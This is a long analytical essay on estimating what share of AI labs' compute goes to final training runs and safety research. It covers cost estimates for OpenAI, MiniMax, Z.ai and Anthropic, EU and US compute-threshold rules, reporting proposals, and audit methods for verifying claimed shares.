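In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors figures that journalists later saw and reported, including projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI took three 2024 figures from those reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized" over several years, which means that OpenAI charged only part of the cost to 2024. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would make the full research cost $2 billion and total research compute, including training, $5 billion. That total would be $4 billion without amortization and $6 billion with a three-year period.

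Epoch AI then estimated the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it knew more about the hardware than about the FLOP, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It therefore multiplied chips by time and price:

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
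| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The midpoints are 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. They are geometric means (the square root of low × high), which suit estimates that could be wrong by the same factor in either direction. They are not Epoch AI's figures.

For the other models, Epoch AI started from FLOP:

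cost = FLOP / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the middle of that range, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the run would take 16 million chip-hours and cost $33 million. Some ranges are much wider. The high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times the low one, and Epoch AI assumed that training the reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of their base models' compute.

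All the final runs together came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

### How the errors combine

GPT-4.5's run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.19 billion if all were at the high end. Both cases are unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel.

Each range in the table runs from the midpoint divided by some factor to the midpoint multiplied by it. The factor is 1.58 for chips, 1.35 for days and 1.41 for price. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the combined factor f follows from

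(ln f)² = (ln 1.58)² + (ln 1.35)² + (ln 1.41)²

This gives f = 1.91, so the run cost between $205 million and $750 million with 80% probability.

The total is also uncertain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that OpenAI's research compute cost between $4 billion and $6 billion, which adds an uncertainty factor of 1.22. GPT-4.5's share of research spending is then 8.0%, with a range of 4.1% to 15.8%. Knowing the number of chips would narrow this range to 4.8–13.2%, more than knowing the exact total from the company's accounts, which would narrow it only to 4.2–15.3%.

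The number of chips and the length of the training run may not be independent. A larger cluster would have finished the same training sooner, so a high chip count probably goes with a short run, and the true range is somewhat narrower.

Errors that several models share make the total more uncertain than unrelated errors do. Suppose a company trains four models, each with a central cost of $10 million and an 80% range of $5 million to $20 million. If all the uncertainty comes from the price of chips, the four costs rise and fall together, and the 80% range for the total is $20 million to $80 million. If the errors are unrelated, that range narrows to about $31 million to $64 million.

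### MiniMax and Z.ai

A single company in a single year might be unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to repeat the exercise in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a random value for each uncertain input, calculated the total cost and repeated this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Within each round, all models had the same price and set of utilisation rates, because Denain and Wu expected any error in these to affect all the models.

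| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies, although OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much as the other two. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

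MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because the research behind Hailuo is still in the base. If the other models cost $17 million, MiniMax's share would be 16% with Hailuo at $5 million and 48% with Hailuo at $51 million. (Denain and Wu say that Hailuo made up about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table.)

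A smaller problem is that the article assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in its main text but 1–10% in its appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the main-text range, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's assumption.

The spending totals used to calculate these shares are also uncertain. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending at $141 million over four quarters, but a separate analysis by Epoch AI puts it at $142 million for the last three of them. If MiniMax spent another $25 million in the remaining quarter, its final-run share would be 19% instead of 22.6%. For Z.ai, Denain and Wu give $216 million for a year, and the other analysis gives $183 million for the second half of it. If both are right, Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold between the two halves, so the two figures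 may not count the same things. The $216 million also covers only fees to outside providers, and adding the cost of Z.ai's own equipment would lower its 12.3% share.

None of this undermines the main finding for OpenAI or Z.ai, because the errors would have to be very large to turn a tenth into a half. But they could explain the gap between MiniMax and the other two.

### From dollars to FLOP

A final-run share of 9.6% in dollars is probably higher in FLOP, because experiments tend to use their chips less well. Suppose every chip-hour costs the same, and final runs reach 30% utilisation while the rest of research reaches 15%. Final runs' share of FLOP is then

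(9.6 × 30) / (9.6 × 30 + 90.4 × 15) = 17.5%

The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the utilisation of its experiments. Outsiders can often estimate the FLOP of a final run from the model, but they cannot do this for thousands of unpublished experiments.

### What the accounts add

Epoch AI also divided the three companies' spending into categories for which it had data, with Anthropic in place of OpenAI:

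| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Research accounted for 60% of compute spending at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. If safety made up the same share of research compute at all three companies, its share of total compute would be more than 1.5 times as large at Z.ai as at Anthropic.

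The Chinese companies' figures come from their prospectuses, but Epoch AI derived Anthropic's from a December 2025 press report. The report gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. It also gave $4.1 billion for training, all of which Epoch AI treated as research compute.

Anthropic's own filings suggest that the press report was about right on total compute. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this was $14.4 billion more than a year earlier, so Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 leaves $2.4 billion for the last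 quarter, a little more than the $2.1 billion spent in the third quarter.

The split between research and serving customers is harder to confirm. Tom's Hardware reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, or 88% of revenue. For the full-year cost to be $2.7 billion, Anthropic would have had to cut that share to about 50% in the second half. This is plausible because the share was 15% in the first half of 2026.

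The filings also show why spending can be a poor measure of chip time within one company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5 billion for short-term capacity, about half of its compute spending. This capacity costs much more per hour than chips under long contracts. If it costs twice as much, half of the spending bought only a third of the chip-hours. If Anthropic used the more expensive chips mainly for customers, research would make up a smaller share of spending than of chip-hours.

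Epoch AI's method can't yet estimate the share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to final training runs. The filing gives a rough denominator for the first half of 2026, but the cost of the final runs is missing because, as *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes, data on the training compute of closed models has been limited since early 2025.

The 2024 figure for OpenAI isn't a reliable estimate for later years or other companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Unless OpenAI trained other large models for release, the share of its research compute that went to final training runs probably fell.

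### Capacity from power and chip data

Outsiders can also estimate the base in chips. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to chips by assuming that OpenAI added each type of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips. Including its share of the server and other equipment, the first chip draws 1,500 watts and the second draws 1,000. The first type accounts for 60% of the power sold, so Epoch AI would assume that OpenAI added 60 megawatts of it, or 40,000 chips, and 40 megawatts of the second type, also 40,000 chips.

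The main doubt is whether the disclosed gigawatts include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they do, in which case the computers would draw less power than the disclosed figure. Epoch AI also checked its power-based estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud bill. The bill implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power-based estimate.

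Estimates for other developers often depend heavily on one uncertain number. The main figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.4 gigawatts, which comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. That is about 74% of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

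To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with its estimate that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which 69% were running. According to Google, cloud services took about half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of that half, mainly through customers' use of its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share is therefore about 46% of the running chips (plausibly 32% to 67%), or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

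Outsiders can also estimate a final training run's share of compute from a company's chip capacity. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2024, it averaged about 214,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.88 billion chip-hours over the year. GPT-4.5's final run, at 185 million chip-hours, would be 9.8% of that. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to research. If chip-hours were split the same way, the run would have taken about 13% of research chip-hours, compared with 8% of research spending.

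The difference comes from the price per chip-hour: OpenAI's compute spending of $6.8 billion divided by 1.88 billion chip-hours is about $3.60, compared with the $2.12 assumed for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have paid more per unit of compute for older chips, its bill may have included other services, or the power method may underestimate its capacity. An estimated share can be off by more than half if the price assumed for the run differs from the average price paid across the total.

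### Counting staff

None of these methods can be used to estimate how much compute goes to safety, so people have looked for substitutes. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate staff numbers after OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide them. The column, which Mint republished in 2026, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

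Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages to count people who work on aligning models with human values, on security, or on preventing harm to users' mental health. It also looked for safety workers among people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty programmes, and fellows on temporary contracts.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but gave no numbers of their own. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic objected that safety is part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. The objection is reasonable, since a profile listing the job title "research engineer" doesn't show what the person works on. But the companies could have settled the dispute by publishing their own counts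 and defining whom they counted.

The result also depends on the date of the headcount. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, after growing by about 170% in a year, so it had roughly 1,960 a year earlier. The same 119 people would be 6.1% of the earlier workforce and 2.2% of the later one.

To convert a staff share to a compute share, an outsider would have to multiply it by the ratio of compute used per safety employee to compute used per average employee. Nobody outside the company knows this ratio. If safety took roughly 4% of all Anthropic's compute, as its published figures suggest, the ratio would be 0.7 with the earlier workforce and 1.8 with the later one, so even with Anthropic's compute figure, an outsider can't tell whether safety staff use more or less compute than their colleagues. The total workforce also includes salespeople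 and lawyers, who may use almost no research compute.

### Counting publications

Finke's count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* has a different problem, because it compares blog posts from OpenAI (since 2016) and Anthropic (since 2021) with papers from Google DeepMind (since 2023). A company has less reason to be selective about which papers it lists than about what it posts on its blog.

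Finke fitted a trend line made of straight segments to each company's classified publications and found that the share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. He called the fall "very robust" but suggested that it might only mean that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. The samples are also small. Anthropic averaged about 17 posts a year, and if half of 17 posts concern safety, a 90% interval for the underlying share runs from about 30% to 70%.

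A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that DeepMind does much more scientific research outside language models than the other two companies. It can publish this work without helping competitors, so it has more non-safety papers even if safety makes up the same share of its language-model research as of theirs.

Counting publications gives each one equal weight, so safety's share of publications can be far from its share of compute. Suppose a company publishes five safety papers that used 1,000 chip-hours each and five capability papers that used 100,000 each. Safety accounts for half of the publications but about 1% of the compute. If the company had kept the capability papers secret, safety would account for all of the publications, but its share of the compute would be the same.

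### Why safety experiments stay hidden

Outsiders can separate final runs from other research compute because each final run leads to a model that people can use and test. Most experiments leave no such evidence. Safety and capability experiments can run on the same chips in the same data centre, so power figures, satellite images and cloud bills don't distinguish them.

Public data therefore sets only very wide limits on the share spent on safety. If final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 and none of that counted as safety, safety could have taken up to 90.4%. Published safety experiments set a very low minimum. The project in which nine AI agents did safety research in April 2026 used about $18,000 of compute, or 0.0003% of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on research and internal use in that half-year. A narrower estimate requires the company's own records of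 what each job was for.

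## What do laws and reporting proposals require companies to count?

AI laws in the EU, California and New York set thresholds for the total compute used to build a single model, because that total is a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how risky, the model may be. A developer whose model passes the threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The laws don't require developers to report what each computing job was for.

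### The European total

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities:

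| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations, and attacks on the model to find its faults | No |
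| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute used to write all 100. A developer can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, but must count the compute the teacher uses to write private training data.

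Whether compute counts has little to do with its purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts because it changes the model's parameters, but testing whether the model could help build a weapon doesn't. Capability research that only teaches engineers how to train better models doesn't count either. For the invented company, the total would include the final run's 504,000 chip-hours but few of the 336,000 used for experiments, whether those experiments were for safety or capabilities.

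The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". For this threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law.

Developers may calculate compute from the hardware or from the model's size and training data. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers must believe their estimate is accurate to within 30% and must document their assumptions. With that margin, if the estimate is 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be just above the threshold of 10²⁵.

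One footnote could lead to a much larger error. It says that 6ND works for dense models (those without separate experts) if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, which is true of practically every language model. Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's width, not its number of parameters, with a twelfth of the context length, so the footnote is probably mistaken. In the earlier GPT-3 example with a long context, attention added almost 90% to 6ND, three times the permitted error.

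A developer should estimate its training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and describing its method. If it doesn't expect to pass that threshold, it must keep monitoring its compute, because any further training it does counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that company can't find out or estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

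According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also document each model's computational resources and energy consumption and give this information on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

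The closest European rule to a compute share is in the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, including compute. Since the resources need only be "appropriate", a developer could presumably comply without calculating a share.

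The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission may still change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and ranked energy reporting lower. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission's counting guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, which is more likely an error than a new edition.

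### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, counts integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, evaluations or failed experiments, so developers have more to decide than in Europe.

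SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally. Chan and colleagues point out that large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use. A company would have to explain how it keeps its research agents under control, but not how many chip-hours those agents use or for what purpose.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 added a requirement that the compute for a model's final training run cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The act also covered a model distilled from such a model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording may not match the current rule.

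### Should safety work count towards a threshold?

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting rules of this kind. The Commission's guidelines follow some of them:

| Principle | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project | Partly: they exclude teacher training, exploratory research and recomputation |
| Exclude resources that were already freely available | For public synthetic data, but apparently not for reused parameters |
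| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Partly: tests don't count, but training a model to refuse requests does |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Yes, within 30% |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | No: one total and a description of the method |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | No: compute only |
| Update the rules regularly | When necessary, with no fixed schedule |

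Some of the principles are meant to close loopholes. A developer could release a half-finished model openly, then exclude it from the next project's total as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. Separate thresholds for cost and compute matter because developers can partly replace one with the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute.

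The exclusion of risk-reducing work is the most relevant to measuring purpose. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model and is considering another 2 × 10²³ to train it to refuse criminal requests. If that training counts, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ and the extra duties begin, so the developer could avoid them by skipping the safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore let developers exclude such training, along with tests for national security risks and the removal of child sexual abuse material from training data.

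An exemption requires someone to decide which work is only about safety. A developer at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could relabel 6 × 10²³ FLOP of ordinary post-training as safety work and report 9.9 × 10²⁴. To limit this, Casper and colleagues would exempt an activity only if its sole purpose is to reduce risks and it doesn't improve capabilities. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form that others could audit. This test depends on both intent and effect, so it has the problems of each. A training run that mixes refusals with ordinary instructions would fail the test unless the developer could separate the two.

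Labelling work as safety lowers a regulated total and raises a reported safety share, so a company would be tempted to overuse the label in either case. A strict definition would guard against this.

Counting safety training toward a compute threshold probably does little to discourage it at present. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2% of its reported chip-hours, so training a model to refuse requests will rarely determine whether the model passes the threshold. The effect could grow as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Even then, the Commission's approach has an advantage, because an inspector can check whether a job changed a model's parameters more easily than why the developer ran it.

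The itemised report would be more useful for measuring purpose than the exemption. For each activity in data preparation, training and testing, the developer would describe its purpose, say whether it served only to reduce risk, and show how it calculated the compute. Adding up the entries would give a safety share for one model's development, but not for the whole company, because the report would leave out customers' use and research unconnected to that model.

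### Reporting compute by research activity

In a report for GovAI, a research organisation, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Metric 12 measures how a company's total compute, in FLOP, is divided among the stages of its work, from pretraining and experimentation to internal inference and external deployment.

Comparing internal inference with customers' use is meant to show how far AI systems have taken over AI research. If internal inference triples in a year while customers' use grows by half, agents are probably doing more of the research, but if both double, the company may simply have grown.

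They rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible, with classification as the main task. One program could label the jobs researchers submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of internal chats and agents. The second is necessary because a single model server may answer requests from many projects, and all of that work would appear as one long job in a record of cluster jobs.

The results would need careful interpretation. A more efficient training method lowers the compute for an activity even if the company does as much of it as before. Customer demand and investor pressure can also change the split between internal and external use. Companies organise their research differently, so their categories may not match.

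A larger limitation for measuring safety is that these categories describe the stage of work rather than its purpose. The invented company's 252,000 chip-hours of capability experiments and 84,000 of safety experiments would appear together as 336,000 chip-hours of experimentation. A company would have to label each job by both stage and purpose to show the share of compute used for safety.

Chan and colleagues consider the figures highly sensitive because they reveal how much compute a company has compared with its rivals and how productively the company uses it. They therefore recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

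Industry totals would only partly hide each company's figures, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose three companies use 10, 20 and 70 million research chip-hours and devote 20%, 10% and 2% of them to safety. The published share would be 5.4%. The smallest company could subtract its own hours and learn that its two rivals together spend 3.8% on safety. The public couldn't tell that the largest company does the least safety research, but a regulator with each company's figures could. That is a reason for the regulator to collect separate figures even if it publishes only the total.

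### What pacing would need

Proposals to pace AI development would need more detailed accounts than any of these laws require. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US to prepare now for IFP's plan. The plan would use incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes "compute accounting", which estimates how much compute a customer's jobs use, from "workload classification", which identifies what kind of jobs they are. Enforcing a law with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold mainly requires compute accounting. No single job can use more compute than the customer's total, so if that total is low enough, a cloud company can rule out a very large training run without knowing what the customer did. Pacing also requires workload classification,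 because a total doesn't show whether compute moved from risky research to safer uses.

The accounts would also have to give amounts, not just shares. Suppose the invented company cuts capability experiments from 15% to 10% of its compute while doubling its chips. Its weekly capability experiments would rise from 252,000 to 336,000 chip-hours, so it could report a large shift away from capability research while using a third more compute for it. Progress may speed up even if the number of chip-hours stays fixed, since better methods and faster chips get more out of each hour.

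If every company had to cut risky research by a third from its recent level, those that had done the most could continue to do the most. A company that expected the rule could also expand its risky research beforehand to raise its limit. Fist and colleagues want to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories, which suggests a common ceiling instead of equal percentage cuts. But a common ceiling works only if all companies classify their research in the same way.

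Finally, the accounts would have to cover all the company's compute, including idle chips and internal tools. Otherwise a company could report a cut in capability research without showing where the compute went.

Fist and colleagues want companies to share information about progress in automating research voluntarily, and oppose a law requiring them to publish it. They would reserve legal mandates for things like risk management and incident reports. Their plan for pacing seems hard to carry out with voluntary figures alone, because the companies with the most to hide could withhold theirs. A government could instead require companies to keep detailed records in order to receive an incentive.

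The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As Fist and colleagues describe them, these duties do not cover how developers divide their compute.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

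Casper and colleagues acknowledge that strict accounting could burden developers. CSET expects common tools to reduce this burden, because small companies could adopt them instead of inventing their own, and cloud companies could issue usage reports in one format. CSET suggests that standards bodies such as NIST and ISO work with large companies that already track their compute. Progress has been slow in Europe. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline.

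Classification would still take staff time. If two experts each spent 15 minutes on every job in a sample of 380, they would need 190 hours in total, or nearly five weeks of one person's work. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute, but a heavy one for a start-up. Thresholds help because they can exempt smaller developers.

A more serious objection is that reporting could reveal commercial secrets. Fist and colleagues reply that frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand most industry-level technical measures. They argue that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial concerns, though they would make exceptions for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

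The first part of this reply is weaker for compute allocation because rivals can't easily work it out for themselves. They might infer from a sudden fall in the share spent on pretraining, for instance, that a new model was nearly ready. Publishing late and in broad categories would reduce this problem. Anthropic released its safety share two months after the week it measured, which suggests that it considers a coarse, delayed figure safe to publish.

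A reported figure can also look more precise than it is. If a developer tells the Commission that a model took 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ within the permitted error. This doesn't affect whether the model passed 10²⁵, because the whole range is above it.

The same error matters more for a compute share. At the invented company, safety experiments made up 6.25% of research FLOP. If the company's estimate for the final run alone could be wrong by 30% in either direction, safety's true share could be anywhere from 5.1% to 8.1%. The company could honestly report "between 5% and 8%", but a regulator couldn't use that range to enforce a 7% minimum.

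## How could a claimed share be checked?

To check a reported share, an outsider has to establish that the total is complete, that each job used as much compute as the company recorded, and that each job served the purpose on its label. These claims need different evidence. For example, an electricity bill can help show whether chips are missing from the total, but it can't show what the company used its chips for.

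Moderate errors in all three can add up to a large error. The invented company reported that safety used 84,000 of its 840,000 research chip-hours. The table shows how safety's share would change if an auditor found each of these errors.

| Finding | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|
| No errors | 10.0% |
| The company left out 100,800 chip-hours of capability research | 8.9% |
| Safety jobs used only 70,000 chip-hours | 8.5% |
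| A quarter of the safety chip-hours went to capability research | 7.5% |
| All three errors | 5.7% |

### Looking for missing chip-hours

Auditors test a total by reconciliation, which means comparing records that should agree and explaining any difference. For compute, an auditor can start with the chips the company could have used. Purchase records and a physical count show the chips it owns, and cloud invoices show those it rents. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, then subtracts the chip-hours that scheduler logs account for, including idle time and repairs.

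Suppose the invented company's inventories and invoices list 10,600 chips, but its scheduler covers only 10,000. The other 600 chips had 100,800 chip-hours in the week, which is more than all the safety experiments used. There may be an innocent explanation. The chips may still be in boxes, or a team may run them with a separate scheduler. If the company can't explain the difference, the auditor can still give a range. Safety's share is 10% if none of the missing hours went to research and 8.9% if all of them went to capability research. (It would be higher if some went to safety, but a company that wants credit for safety work should have to show where it happened.)

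A cloud company's invoice is better evidence than the developer's own log because the developer can't easily change the invoice. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could ask customers to declare what they are running, then compare the declarations with the hardware the customers rent. If a customer declares small experiments but rents thousands of chips joined by a fast network, the cloud company has a reason to ask questions. A developer with its own data centres has no outside record, so the physical count matters more.

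Electricity use provides a rougher check. Suppose a busy chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and an idle one draws 0.4. The hours in the invented company's logs would then use about 1,880 megawatt-hours, and the 600 missing chips would add 121 if they were busy all week. A meter reading 6% above the expected total could reveal them. But if the auditor's figure for a busy chip were 5% too low, that error alone would produce three-quarters of that gap. An error of this size is likely because power use depends on the work, and it differed by 8% between Olmo 3's development and final training.

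Published accounts can expose only very large omissions. According to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would buy about 5 billion H100-equivalent hours at $2 an hour, or 2.5 billion at $4. The growth rate is more useful to an auditor because it shows how much error mismatched dates can cause. Fourfold growth in a year is 41% growth in a quarter. If chip-hours grew as fast as spending, a company that divided this quarter's safety compute by last quarter's total would overstate its share by 41%.

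### Recalculating and repeating a job

An auditor can compare a job's hours in the scheduler log with the arithmetic the job needed. Suppose a company says it used 84,000 H100 chip-hours on a safety experiment in which it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the training needed 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take about 4,200 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The recorded hours imply a utilisation of 2%. The chips may have been idle most of the time, or the company may also have used them to generate a lot of text, but it should be able to show which.

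This check works best for training runs. When a researcher spends a day studying a model's inner workings in a code notebook, there is no token count to calculate from, so the auditor has to rely on the scheduler log and readings of how busy the chips were. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses building meters into chips to record clock cycles or other signs of activity. A report signed by secure hardware would be harder to alter than an ordinary log.

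The recalculation also relies on the company's description of its model and data. An inspector can test that description by repeating part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed such a system for enforcing rules on very large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it produced them. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

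*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces ways to check a developer's training records without repeating the whole run. The developer hands over its code, its training data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the data recorded for the next segment, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Small differences are acceptable because chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding.

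They also found a test that needs less compute. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the text in the record, the developer probably trained on something else. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 300 times as many for each token, so these experiments don't establish that the tests would work for a frontier model.

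How much of a run an inspector must repeat depends on how many segments its checkpoints divide it into. Suppose 5% of the segments don't match the record, and the inspector wants a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the run has 100 segments, the inspector must repeat 45. If it has 1,000, then 59 are enough, or 5.9% of the run. But more segments require more storage. Reflection saved 7.7 terabytes at each checkpoint in Beam's pretraining, so 1,000 checkpoints of that size would take up 7,700 terabytes.

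Successfully repeating the recorded training shows that it produces the model. The developer could still have run other jobs without recording them, and the model could have been for any purpose.

### Drawing jobs to check their purpose

Nobody can calculate a job's purpose, so the auditor has to read what the researchers wrote and look at what they did with the results. There is far too much to read in full. Reuters reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. But a fairly small random sample is enough to test the jobs' purpose labels.

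The invented company labelled 84,000 chip-hours as safety, and it could number them in order. The auditor would pick 59 of these numbers at random and examine the job each one belongs to. Each pick would be 20 times as likely to land on a job of 2,000 chip-hours as on a job of 100.

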